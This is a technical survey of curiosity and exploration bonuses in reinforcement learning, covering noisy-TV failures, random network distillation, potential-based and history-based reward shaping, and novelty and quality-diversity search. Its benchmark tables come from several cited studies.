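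The researchers tested the method with no task reward on 12 tasks, five of which had a noisy TV that the agent's actions affected. In three noisy MiniGrid mazes, random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module almost never succeeded, while plain disagreement and conditional information gain still did. Without noise, the new method had about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement in a maze with many rooms. It had the best overall score, but other methods did better on some tasks. In one maze without noise, a method that rewards varied states had about twice as many successes, and in a noisy puzzle a hybrid method did best, which the researchers could not explain.

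The new method still needs an ensemble of models (five in this case) and checks for overlap only within imagined plans of about 15 steps. The computation needed to measure overlap grows with the cube of the plan's length, so it might become impractical for episodes of several hundred steps.

### Subtracting what nobody can learn

A third approach estimates the irreducible error directly and subtracts it. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues use a network with two outputs, one for the next state and one for the expected noise, Σ:

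i = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a)

The designer picks λ, the weight on the noise estimate. If λ is too low, noise still earns a reward, and if it is too high, the agent ignores things it could learn. The second output adds little computation, but the noise estimate takes time to learn. In the digit test by Hou and colleagues, this method took about 400 steps to stop rewarding either transition, and until then it gave the random one a larger reward.

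Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, starts from a broader aim. It tries to reward each step for the improvement that training brings across everything the agent has seen. Suppose the error for one cell of a grid is 7 when the agent visits, and later falls to 5, then 4, then 2. The falls of 2, 1 and 2 add up to 7 − 2. If later improvements count in full, with no discounting, only the error at the visit and the error at the end of training matter. The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic c, estimates it:

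i = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

The critic trains on the error that remains after each update of the model. The reward is the raw prediction error if c is zero, and the drop in error from a single update if c is the error after that update. A learned critic averages over many visits and over similar places. It can also learn faster than the model, because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict.

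The test world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of one another's patterns. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The model predicts the pattern from the agent's row and column. The agent starts in the random right half, at the border, and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent there.

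| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, fed the picture | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation, fed the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a table as critic | 1.91 | 32% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a network as critic | 1.86 | 71% |
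| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw prediction error learned nothing useful about the left half. Curiosity-Critic performed almost as well as the version given the true noise level. Curiosity-Critic's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the better form of random network distillation. Random movement also did well, because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is one step from the start. It would probably do much worse in a maze with obstacles.

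Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain these results. The count bonus kept the agent there longer than random movement did, yet the model's error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the error to the time the agent spent on random cells, but an agent moving randomly spent even more time on them. The order of visits may matter, since the model trained on one observation at a time with no stored data and could forget earlier cells.

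The grid's noise is also unusually easy to cancel. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every pixel of a random picture, it is wrong by exactly 0.5 on each, so its error is always 7.07 and an accurate critic cancels it completely. Noise elsewhere usually produces larger errors on some visits than on others. Because the program replaces negative rewards with zero, above-average errors would then give a positive reward and below-average errors would give none. The television would therefore still provide some reward on average, even with a perfect critic.

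The critic's overestimates of noise are also harder to correct than its underestimates. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning and collects the examples that correct the mistake. But the reward disappears when the critic overestimates the noise in a learnable place, so the agent has no reason to go back. The agent in this experiment moved at random 30% of the time, which would have reduced the problem.

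### When random network distillation resists noise

The two results for random network distillation, 2.22 and 6.84, came from setups that differed only in the networks' input. When the input was the agent's row and column, the predictor received the same 900 inputs repeatedly, so its error shrank much like a count bonus. When the input was the picture, almost every visit to the random half produced a new one, because 200 black or white pixels allow 2²⁰⁰ patterns.

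Because the target network in random network distillation is fixed, the correct prediction for a given input is never random, but the input itself still can be. The method therefore resists random switching between familiar sights but remains vulnerable to sights that are new each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a repeated action leaves the agent in one of two rooms it already knows, so the bonus fades in both. The bonus for watching a television with 32 fixed pictures would also fade once the predictor had learned all 32, whereas fresh static could keep attracting the agent for much longer. This difference explains how OpenAI could describe the method as immune to noisy televisions even though it failed in the noisy MiniGrid mazes.

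Feeding the networks only the agent's position avoids the static, but the designer must know beforehand that position is what matters. This also doesn't direct the agent to places where it can learn. In the grid, the agent split its time almost evenly between the two halves.

### A learner that looks for a goal

An agent may not need a separate exploration bonus if it is given a goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The agent receives a description of one goal state and no reward from the environment. It learns features for each state and moves towards states whose features resemble those of the goal. At first, nearly every state resembles the goal. When the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their features less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves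 on to other states. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more.

One experiment compared the goal-seeking learner with random network distillation in a maze of four rooms, 11 units on a side. In one room, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step. Agents with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room, even after they had found the goal. They covered 91% of all combinations of position and extra number, while the goal-seeking learner covered 36%. Without the noise, the goal-seeking learner covered slightly more of the maze (90% versus 82%), so its lower coverage with the noise was not due to being less active in general.

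The difference in success was much smaller. Noise lowered the goal-seeking learner's success rate by about 8%, from 98%, and random network distillation's by about 11%, from 90%. The novelty bonus also received the random number as part of its input, which is the condition under which it fails.

When Bastankhah and colleagues gave part of the maze the same features as the goal, the learner made detours to it even on its way to the real goal. When the goal did not exist, a simplified version of the learner eventually wandered at random. The learner also needs somebody to specify the goal, so it can't be used for exploration with no fixed aim.

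### Evidence from larger worlds

The four-room result comes from one small maze. Bhaskara and Wang tested Curiosity-Critic only in their grid, where the agent chose among neighbouring cells without planning ahead. They name Atari games and simulated robots as next steps. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that another method, which rewards the agent for reaching places where the outcomes it has seen still look improbable, explores well despite a noisy TV. That test also used a grid, though a larger one (256 by 256).

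Learning progress monitoring has stronger support. Hou and colleagues modified Atari games so that the screen showed a random photograph whenever the agent chose to stand idle. Learning progress monitoring did best in four of six games, and its score in Space Invaders fell by only 3.9% when they added the noise. The competing method that scored highest in the original Space Invaders lost its entire score with the noise added. But an agent can avoid this kind of noise by never standing idle. They also tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, where it began to score within 20 million steps, but that test measured exploration with rare rewards rather than resistance to a noisy TV.

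Randomly repeated actions are a harder test because the agent cannot avoid them. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error agent, in Montezuma's Revenge with such repeats. With no task reward, the agent stopped finding new rooms almost immediately. The paper's modified version also gives the predictor a learned summary of the random part of each outcome, so only the non-random part can produce an error. With that change, the agent explored most of the rooms, and it did as well as the original when actions were not repeated. These results come from three runs in one game.

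## Combining a bonus with the task reward

An exploration bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives a bonus of 0.05 that never fades. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an agent that never finishes earns a discounted total of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the best policy is to never finish. With a bonus below 0.01 a step, never finishing is worth less than 1, and the agent does better to finish at once.

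The threshold of 0.01 depends on γ. Designers often raise γ to make distant task rewards count for more, but raising it to 0.999 lowers the threshold to 0.001. The distance to the exit doesn't affect the threshold, because an agent on its way there collects the same bonuses as one that wanders.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra rewards for a MiniGrid map with a key and a locked door. One of its reward functions gave 0.02 for every forward step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, walking forever yields up to 2, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

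A bonus that shrinks with repeated visits is safer. If the bonus is 0.05/√n on the nth visit to a state, it falls to 0.01 on the 25th visit, and the agent soon gains nothing by staying there. But a map with 10,000 squares allows 240,000 visits with a bonus above 0.01, so the agent may still put off finishing for a long time.

### Choosing a weight

The simplest way to control the bonus is to multiply it by a small fixed weight β, but the right value varies greatly between environments. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the weights by hand for each of their five MiniGrid maps. For the intrinsic curiosity module, they chose 0.1 on one map and 0.000001 on another, which practically switches the bonus off.

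Wang and colleagues tried three weights for the random network distillation bonus. On a small map with a key and a door, agents succeeded 100% of the time with a weight of 0.01, 15% with 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. Agents with no bonus succeeded 99.8% of the time, so even the best weight made almost no difference. On a larger version of the map, where a bonus might have been useful, success stayed below 1% with all three weights.

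A designer can also shrink the weight during training. If the bonus in the first example starts at 0.05 and halves every million steps, it drops below 0.01 after about 2.3 million steps, and finishing then becomes the better choice. But the designer has to guess how long exploration will take. If the agent hasn't found the exit by then, the bonus may be too weak to lead it there.

Other methods adjust the weight of the bonus according to results. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two, EIPO and AIRS. EIPO uses constrained optimisation, which maximises one quantity subject to a condition on another and adjusts the balance between them as it runs. It reduces the weight of the bonus when the agent no longer needs to explore. AIRS switches between several kinds of bonus according to the task return it expects from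 each.

Both methods set the balance for the whole environment at once, although an agent may know one region well and another hardly at all. Nguyen and Nguyen's own method, ACWI, gives each state its own weight:

r = e + αβ(s)i

Here α is a fixed number and β(s) is the output of a small network, limited to between 0.1 and 2. Training adjusts the network so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward the agent earns afterwards. If two corridors give equal bonuses but only the first tends to lead to task reward, training raises β in the first and lowers it in the second. A penalty keeps β close to 1 where there is little evidence either way.

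In four of five MiniGrid maps, agents with ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between runs than agents with fixed weights. In the fifth, a large empty room, ACWI had no clear advantage. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the task return, which was nearly always zero there and so left nothing to correlate with. In general, the method cannot distinguish useful from useless exploration before the agent has found any task reward.

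The comparison with fixed weights may also have been uneven. ACWI used an α of 0.001, but it is unclear from the paper whether α also applied to the fixed weights, which ranged from 0.1 to 2. If it did not, ACWI's largest possible weight was one-fiftieth of the smallest fixed weight, and its advantage might come simply from a smaller bonus.

### Training many policies at once

A single weight has to suit both exploring and doing the task well. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this compromise by training a family of policies. Each policy has its own weight βⱼ, from zero up to a chosen maximum, and learns from the reward e + βⱼi. One network represents all the policies and takes the weight as an input, so setting the weight to zero switches exploration off. The policies share their experience, so the zero-weight policy can learn from rewards that a more exploratory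 one found.

Two policies would be enough in principle, but they might behave very differently. Intermediate weights make the change between them gradual, which makes training more efficient. The discount factor also varies, from 0.997 for the zero-weight policy to 0.99 for the most exploratory one. A task reward 300 steps away keeps 41% of its value under the zero-weight policy's discount factor, but only 5% under the most exploratory policy's. The exploratory policies have less need to look far ahead because bonuses arrive at almost every step.

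Never Give Up needs a policy without a bonus because its bonus never fades away completely:

i = i_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, i_episode, is approximately 1/√n, where n measures how many similar states the agent has seen in the current episode. The program compares states using features from an inverse model and clears its memory of them when the episode ends. The multiplier α, unrelated to the α in ACWI, comes from random network distillation. It is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the current prediction error exceeds its average.

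Suppose i_episode is 0.5. If the distillation error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the bonus is 1.5. In a familiar place, α may be below 1, but the formula raises it to 1, so the bonus is still 0.5. The agent therefore gets a bonus again in the next episode for a corridor it has walked a thousand times, which gives it a reason to return to partly explored areas. To make the changing reward easier to learn from, the network receives the previous bonus as an input and has a memory of the episode.

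Badia and colleagues report that their agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall, where random network distillation had found no positive reward. The agent was the first to score there without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. It also doubled its base learner's performance in the Atari games known for hard exploration.

*Agent57* (2020) adds a way to choose among the policies. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm selects a weight and discount factor as a pair, then observes the episode's undiscounted task return. It favours pairs with high returns but adds a margin for pairs it has rarely tried, following the same optimism as the count bonus. It uses only recent episodes because the policies are still learning. The same algorithm picks the best policy for the final evaluation.

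Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed far less experience. But the bandit shares a weakness with ACWI. While every policy's task return is zero, the bandit has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping gives an agent extra rewards without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

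F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, forming a telescoping sum. If the agent continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the term for the latest state shrinks towards zero and only −φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices cannot affect where it started, so the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount without changing their ranking. If the episode ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero.

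Suppose a room has a potential of 5, the corridor outside has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 for entering the room and 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 for each further step inside. If it stays forever, these penalties, discounted back to the moment of entry, add up to −4.95, which exactly cancels the reward that encouraged it to enter.

### Potentials that depend on history

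A potential that depends only on the current state can't reward novelty, because whether a state is new depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the method to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history h, meaning every state, action and reward so far:

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Here h′ is the history after one more step. The potential might be the number of different squares the agent has ever visited. With ten squares visited and γ at 0.99, a step onto a new square earns 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and a step onto one already visited earns −0.1.

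To explain which potentials are useful, Lidayan and colleagues consider an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of its experience and plans for what it may learn later. Let V\*(s, h) be the ideal learner's expected return from state s with history h, and let h₀ be its history at the very start. They split this value into two parts:

- The value of opportunity, V\*(s, h₀), is what the state is worth to a learner that has learned nothing yet.
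- The value of information, V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀), is the change in expected return that comes from what the learner now knows.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each step of eating gives a reward of 21. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has food worth 150 a step; otherwise it has none. Each move between the plants gives a reward of −5. If γ is 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Checking the bush, and returning if it has no food, is worth 600, so the value of opportunity on the weed is 600.

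A learner that plans as if it will never change its policy misses this. It compares 420 for staying with 280 for moving to the bush permanently, so it never checks the bush. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning algorithms effectively plan this way, which is why rewards for gathering information can help them.

Suppose the caterpillar is on the weed and already knows what the bush holds. If there is food, its expected return is 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. If there is none, its expected return is 420 and the information is worth −180, because the caterpillar can no longer hope to find food there. The probability-weighted average value of the information is 62.5.

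Count bonuses, prediction error and information gain are all meant to signal the value of information, while a reward for getting closer to a known goal signals the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it doesn't match the value it is meant to signal. For example, watching a noisy TV lengthens the agent's history and produces large prediction errors, but the value of information stays at zero because nothing on the screen helps the agent get more reward.

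### What the proofs guarantee

Lidayan and colleagues prove two main results. The first concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program searches for a good learning algorithm. Extra rewards that guide this search are guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged only if they come from a potential over histories. Rewards of any other form would lead the search to a worse algorithm in at least one environment.

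They tested this with two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, giving each learner ten pulls. When learners got an extra reward for pulling the first machine that had paid out, the search led to a learner that stuck with its first winner, even when that was the worse machine. When they instead used the number of those pulls as a potential, the search reached the best strategy, and sooner than with no extra reward.

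Their second result covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where the potential must be bounded and must never fall during training. One such potential is the number of squares ever visited. Over an episode of N steps, the extra rewards add up to γᴺφ(end) − φ(start). The starting potential is the same for every policy, so a policy can gain an advantage from these rewards only by raising the potential during the episode. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, it must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on a policy that maximises the combined return also achieves nearly the highest possible task return.

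This proof requires all episodes to have the same length. Suppose the agent has visited 95 squares and γ is 0.99. Each step that reaches nothing new then gives a bonus of −0.95, so an agent could gain by ending the episode early. If episodes vary in length, the program has to add all the remaining extra rewards when an episode ends. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the bonus will keep distorting the agent's choices, or whether training will find the best policy.

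Prediction error doesn't meet the second theorem's condition, because it rises when the agent watches a noisy TV and falls when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues therefore replace it with two potentials. The first is the error of a frozen model, similar to the error in random network distillation, and depends only on the current state. If this error is high in front of the TV, the agent gains a bonus on arrival but loses it again by staying, as in the room with a potential of 5. The second is the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. Accuracy on static soon stops improving, so this potential stops rising. The program can update the frozen model and the fixed set between training batches, but not within an episode.

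The researchers tested this in a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a noisy TV near the start. With a large enough weight, ordinary curiosity made the agent watch the TV and earn almost no task reward. With the two potentials, the agent learned to reach the far end sooner than it did with no extra reward. However, the researchers wrote the frozen model by hand and gave it larger errors in the states closer to the reward. That choice may partly explain the faster learning, but it does not explain the protection against the TV.

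A test with Mountain Car, the valley-climbing task, shows that shaping guaranteed to preserve the best policy may still not help the agent learn. When the car earned a reward for its distance from the lowest point, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using distance as an ordinary potential left the best policy unchanged but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. When the potential was instead the greatest distance reached so far, rolling back no longer reduced it, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

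### Generalised reward matching

Lidayan and colleagues' method prevents a bonus from changing which policy is best, but it requires a suitable potential. Grant Forbes and co-workers developed generalised reward matching to do the same for any existing bonus.

For example, an earlier method from the same group changes the potential at the last step of each episode to cancel all the bonuses the agent has received. If the bonuses total 0.5 and there is no discounting, the last step subtracts 0.5. The agent still receives bonuses early in the episode, but it cannot raise its total reward by collecting more of them.

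Lidayan and colleagues object that this cancellation treats information as worthless once an episode ends. If the agent learns in one episode that a corridor is a dead end, it can use that knowledge in the next. The cancellation protects the task, but it also removes any overall reward for learning.

### Do newer bonuses explore better?

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, noted that published Atari results often differed in learning algorithm and training length as well as in the bonus. They therefore tested every bonus with the same algorithm, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of training. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and used those settings in the other games.

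In Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods did better than a learner that explored only by taking occasional random actions. But pseudo-counts, a bonus from 2016, scored about 5,000 points, about the same as the newer bonuses. In five of six games known for hard exploration, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions, and in Gravitar they did clearly worse.

The results were even worse in easy games. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game but one, while random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module only matched random exploration. This fits the later finding that exploration bonuses can slow learning in simulated robots with frequent task rewards.

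These results suggest that the bonus alone didn't explain random network distillation's large lead over pseudo-counts. They don't refute its original score of 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge, because that score came from almost ten times as many frames, and Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus formula, without additions such as separate value heads. The choice of learner also matters. With PPO, the bonus had greatly raised the score in Venture, but Taïga and colleagues saw no visible benefit in that game with Rainbow.

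### Covering the map and finishing the task

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents that cover more of a map also do better at the task. They compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, with five runs each: visit counts, the intrinsic curiosity module, randomness in the agent's actions, and DIAYN. DIAYN trains an agent in several distinct skills (ten in this study) and rewards it for reaching states that reveal which skill it is using. The DIAYN agents practised these skills before training on the task.

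When agents received a short description of each visible square, they learned fastest with a visit-count bonus in every map. DIAYN had the widest coverage in three of the four maps but generally the lowest task return. It rewards an agent for making its skills easy to tell apart, which the agent can do by going to a different corner with each skill, without learning to fetch a key and open a door.

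Finding the reward once also didn't ensure that agents would quickly find it again. In the map with a key and a door, agents rewarded for random actions found the goal before agents with the curiosity module did, but took longer to reach it a third time. Nguyen and Nguyen attributed ACWI's failure in an empty room to an almost total lack of reward. That may not be the full explanation, because agents with no bonus first reached the goal in an empty room of the same size after about 15,000 frames.

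Counting worked badly when agents received images. The program grouped similar images with a simple code before counting them, and this code often missed the details that mattered. Rewarding random actions, which doesn't require recognising similar states, did slightly better in two of the maps.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues studied how bonuses change an agent's behaviour, with and without generalised reward matching. They measured how differently two policies divide their time between the squares of a map:

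D = (1/N) Σ |S − S′|

S and S′ are the numbers of times the two policies visit a square, and N is the number of steps each policy takes. The result is 0 if the two policies' visit counts match on every square and 2 if they visit no squares in common. The table compares agents trained with each bonus to agents trained without one. "Matched" means with generalised reward matching.

| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
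|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit count, matched | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Random actions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Random actions, matched | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity module | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity module, matched | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Matching brought behaviour closer to that of agents without a bonus in only five of the 12 comparisons. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the best policy rather than the one an agent has reached when training stops. An empty room also has many good routes, so two successful agents can behave very differently. Agents without a bonus are an imperfect standard too, since they failed to learn a good policy in two of ten runs on each of two maps, the one with the key and the one with coloured doors.

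Matching also had mixed effects on success. In the largest map with a key, it raised the number of successful runs with a count bonus from four to six out of ten. In the map with red and blue doors, it lowered the number from ten to seven. Agents rewarded for random actions learned to ignore the blue door. Matching partly corrected this, but their movements became erratic.

All three bonuses lowered the average return in the map with four rooms, and matching prevented the loss only for the bonus that rewards random actions. Kayal and colleagues, however, had found that a count bonus worked best there. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that Kayal's study may have trained each agent on a single layout, which would make the task easier. Different weights may also have contributed to the conflicting results. The count bonus had a weight of 0.005 in Kayal's study and 1 in Villalobos-Arias's,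 although the two programs may not have scaled rewards in the same way.

### Rewards written by a language model

Wang and colleagues compared random network distillation with task-specific reward functions, which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in Python from a description of the map. In one version, the agent trained with the model's first function. In another, the program ran short trials, reported the results and likely mistakes to the model, and let it revise the function up to three times. The table shows average success over ten runs, each with 3,000 episodes of main training. The weight for random network distillation was 0.1.

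| Map | No extra reward | Written once | Revised | Written by hand | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, key and door | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| Larger, key and door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

The task-specific rewards helped most when the task had clear stages, such as picking up a key. In the four-room map, which has no such stages, every extra reward lowered success, much as Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found.

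The comparison favours the written rewards because they could use the agent's position, what it was carrying and descriptions of events, whereas random network distillation uses no information about the task. Training was also probably short, given that agents without a bonus learned the larger key map in eight of ten runs in the study by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues. A novelty bonus might have done better with more time.

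Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from general advice about common mistakes. On the corridor map, success was 86.7% with the full feedback, 70.7% when the model received the general advice and the trial results but no diagnosis of its own function, and 11.5% with the trial results alone. Wang and colleagues then gave the same advice to models that wrote the function only once and compared them with models that revised it, using three language models on two maps. None of the six differences was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

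## When is something new also interesting?

Many of the bonuses described so far would reward a page of random letters as readily as a good poem nobody has read. To be creative, an agent needs some way to tell which new things are worth having. Some researchers judge a new thing by how much the agent can still learn from it, and others by whether it is moderately novel, by a separate measure of quality, or by a model of human taste. Still others argue that novelty alone can be enough.

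### Interest as compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data interest an observer for as long as the observer is finding shorter ways to describe them. His ideal agent stores everything it has experienced and keeps trying to compress the record, using any regularity it can find. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

i = bits(before) − bits(after)

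An observer sees three strings of 1,000 digits. Without a known pattern, each string takes about 3,322 bits to store, or 3.32 bits per digit. The first is all sevens, which the observer immediately shortens to "1,000 sevens", leaving nothing more to save. The second is random and will always take about 3,322 bits. The third begins 14159265 and looks just as random until the observer recognises the decimals of π and replaces them with a short program of, say, 300 bits. This saves about 3,000 bits, after which the string is as boring as the sevens.

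Schmidhuber equates subjective beauty with how short an observer's description of the data is, and interest with how fast that description is getting shorter. An unusually large reduction counts as a "discovery". For example, Newton's law of gravity shortens the description of every falling apple, and general relativity accounts for many of the deviations from Newton's predictions.

Compression progress is learning progress measured over the whole record instead of a single prediction. This matters for the coin toss discussed earlier, where a model could earn a reward by moving its prediction towards the result it had just seen. Memorising random digits doesn't shorten the compressed record if the memorised digits count towards its length.

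*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) offers the plausible hypothesis that sustained learning progress would make a separate novelty reward redundant, because a learner can keep improving only if it keeps encountering information it has not yet learned.

The theory's main difficulty is that a regularity can be new and learnable but worthless. An agent could spend years learning the bus timetables of one town after another. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks. That may be true in general, but it doesn't help the agent choose between timetables and physics. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description of data, so what counts as interesting depends on the compressor the agent uses.

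### Berlyne's curve

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that interest rises with novelty up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U. A variation on a familiar tune is more interesting than the tune itself or random notes. If novelty n runs from 0 to 1, the simple formula 4n(1 − n) has this shape. It gives 1 when n is 0.5, but only 0.36 when n is 0.1 or 0.9.

If this curve is used as a reward, an agent can keep earning the maximum after it has nothing left to learn. For example, a string in which every other digit is a seven and the rest are random is half as unpredictable as a fully random string. That keeps it at the peak of the curve forever, even though an observer soon learns all there is to learn about it. Similarly, an agent with this reward might keep watching a television with static on half the screen.

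Schmidhuber denies that any ratio of expected to unexpected is objectively ideal. On his theory, interest comes from progress in compressing what one observes. It would peak at moderate novelty because the observer has already compressed what is very familiar and cannot yet compress what is very strange. The location of the peak would depend on the observer, which would explain why a beginner and an expert enjoy different music.

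People may not aim for a constant level of novelty. In *Creative foraging*, Hart, Mayo and colleagues (2017) had people search for new and valuable shapes made of ten connected squares. Players would discover a category, such as letters or aeroplanes, produce several examples of it, and then leave it to explore again.

### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that pursuing a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. To escape a woven finger trap, you must first push your fingers together, which seems to make things worse. A search that scores every attempt by its closeness to the goal would discard that step. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. Since nobody knows in advance which steps will be useful, they propose rewarding any behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour.

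Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of small neural networks. The program tries out each network, scores its behaviour, and makes altered copies of the networks that score highest. The score of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances of 1, 4 and 7, the novelty score is their average, 4. Each behaviour is compared with the current population and with a permanent archive of behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared, so the search gains little by returning to old ones. Unlike an exploration bonus, the score applies to a whole attempt rather than a single step.

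Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot in two mazes that had dead ends close to the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with each of three scores: how close the robot finished to the goal, how novel its final position was, and a random number. Each run had up to 250,000 attempts.

| Score | Easier maze solved | Average attempts needed | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
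| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 56,334 | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 18,274 | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random number | 21 of 40 runs | not given | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, selecting networks for progress toward the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that walked significantly further than those evolved for distance. A walker that falls over in a new way earns a high score, but once the search has tried the easy ways of falling, staying upright is the next new behavior.

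Humans guided the search more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose to describe each behaviour by the robot's final position, which also determines success. If they had recorded only how often the robot turned, the search would have rewarded any new number of turns.

They also tested other descriptions of behaviour. Recording 200 positions along the route worked about as well as recording only the final position. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid also made little difference until the grid was only four squares by four, when the search took about three times as many attempts. But describing each behaviour by its distance from the goal cut the number of successful runs to 11 of 40. This description treats two robots as identical if they finish equally far from the goal on opposite sides of the maze, so it can fail to distinguish a useful step from a dead end. The amount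 of detail therefore seems to matter less than whether the description separates behaviours that lead to different places.

Novelty search also relies on the number of ways to be different being limited. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the harder maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Aiming for the goal succeeded in 2 of 100. Writing also offers a practically unlimited number of ways to be different, since 1,000 random letters can form 26¹⁰⁰⁰ different pages.

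### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search adds a measure of value to novelty search. It divides the possible behaviours into regions, often called niches, and keeps the best candidate found in each. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) writes the aim of MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this kind, as

for every region Nᵢ, maximise Q(θ) subject to b(θ) ∈ Nᵢ

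Here θ is a candidate, Q(θ) its quality and b(θ) its behaviour. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

```
archive = empty table              # one place per region

repeat:
    parent = random candidate from archive
    child  = altered copy of parent
    r      = region(child)
    if archive[r] is empty or quality(child) > quality(archive[r]):
        archive[r] = child
```

Suppose the program designs chairs, the regions are numbers of legs, and quality is the weight a chair can hold. The archive contains a four-legged chair that holds 150 kilograms, and the program now produces a three-legged one that holds 40. A search for strength alone would discard the new chair. Quality-diversity search keeps it, because it is the first with three legs. Another three-legged chair that holds 60 kilograms would replace it, but one that holds 30 would not. The first chair in a region gets in by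 being new, and later ones have to be better. (Go-Explore's archive of game states follows a similar principle.)

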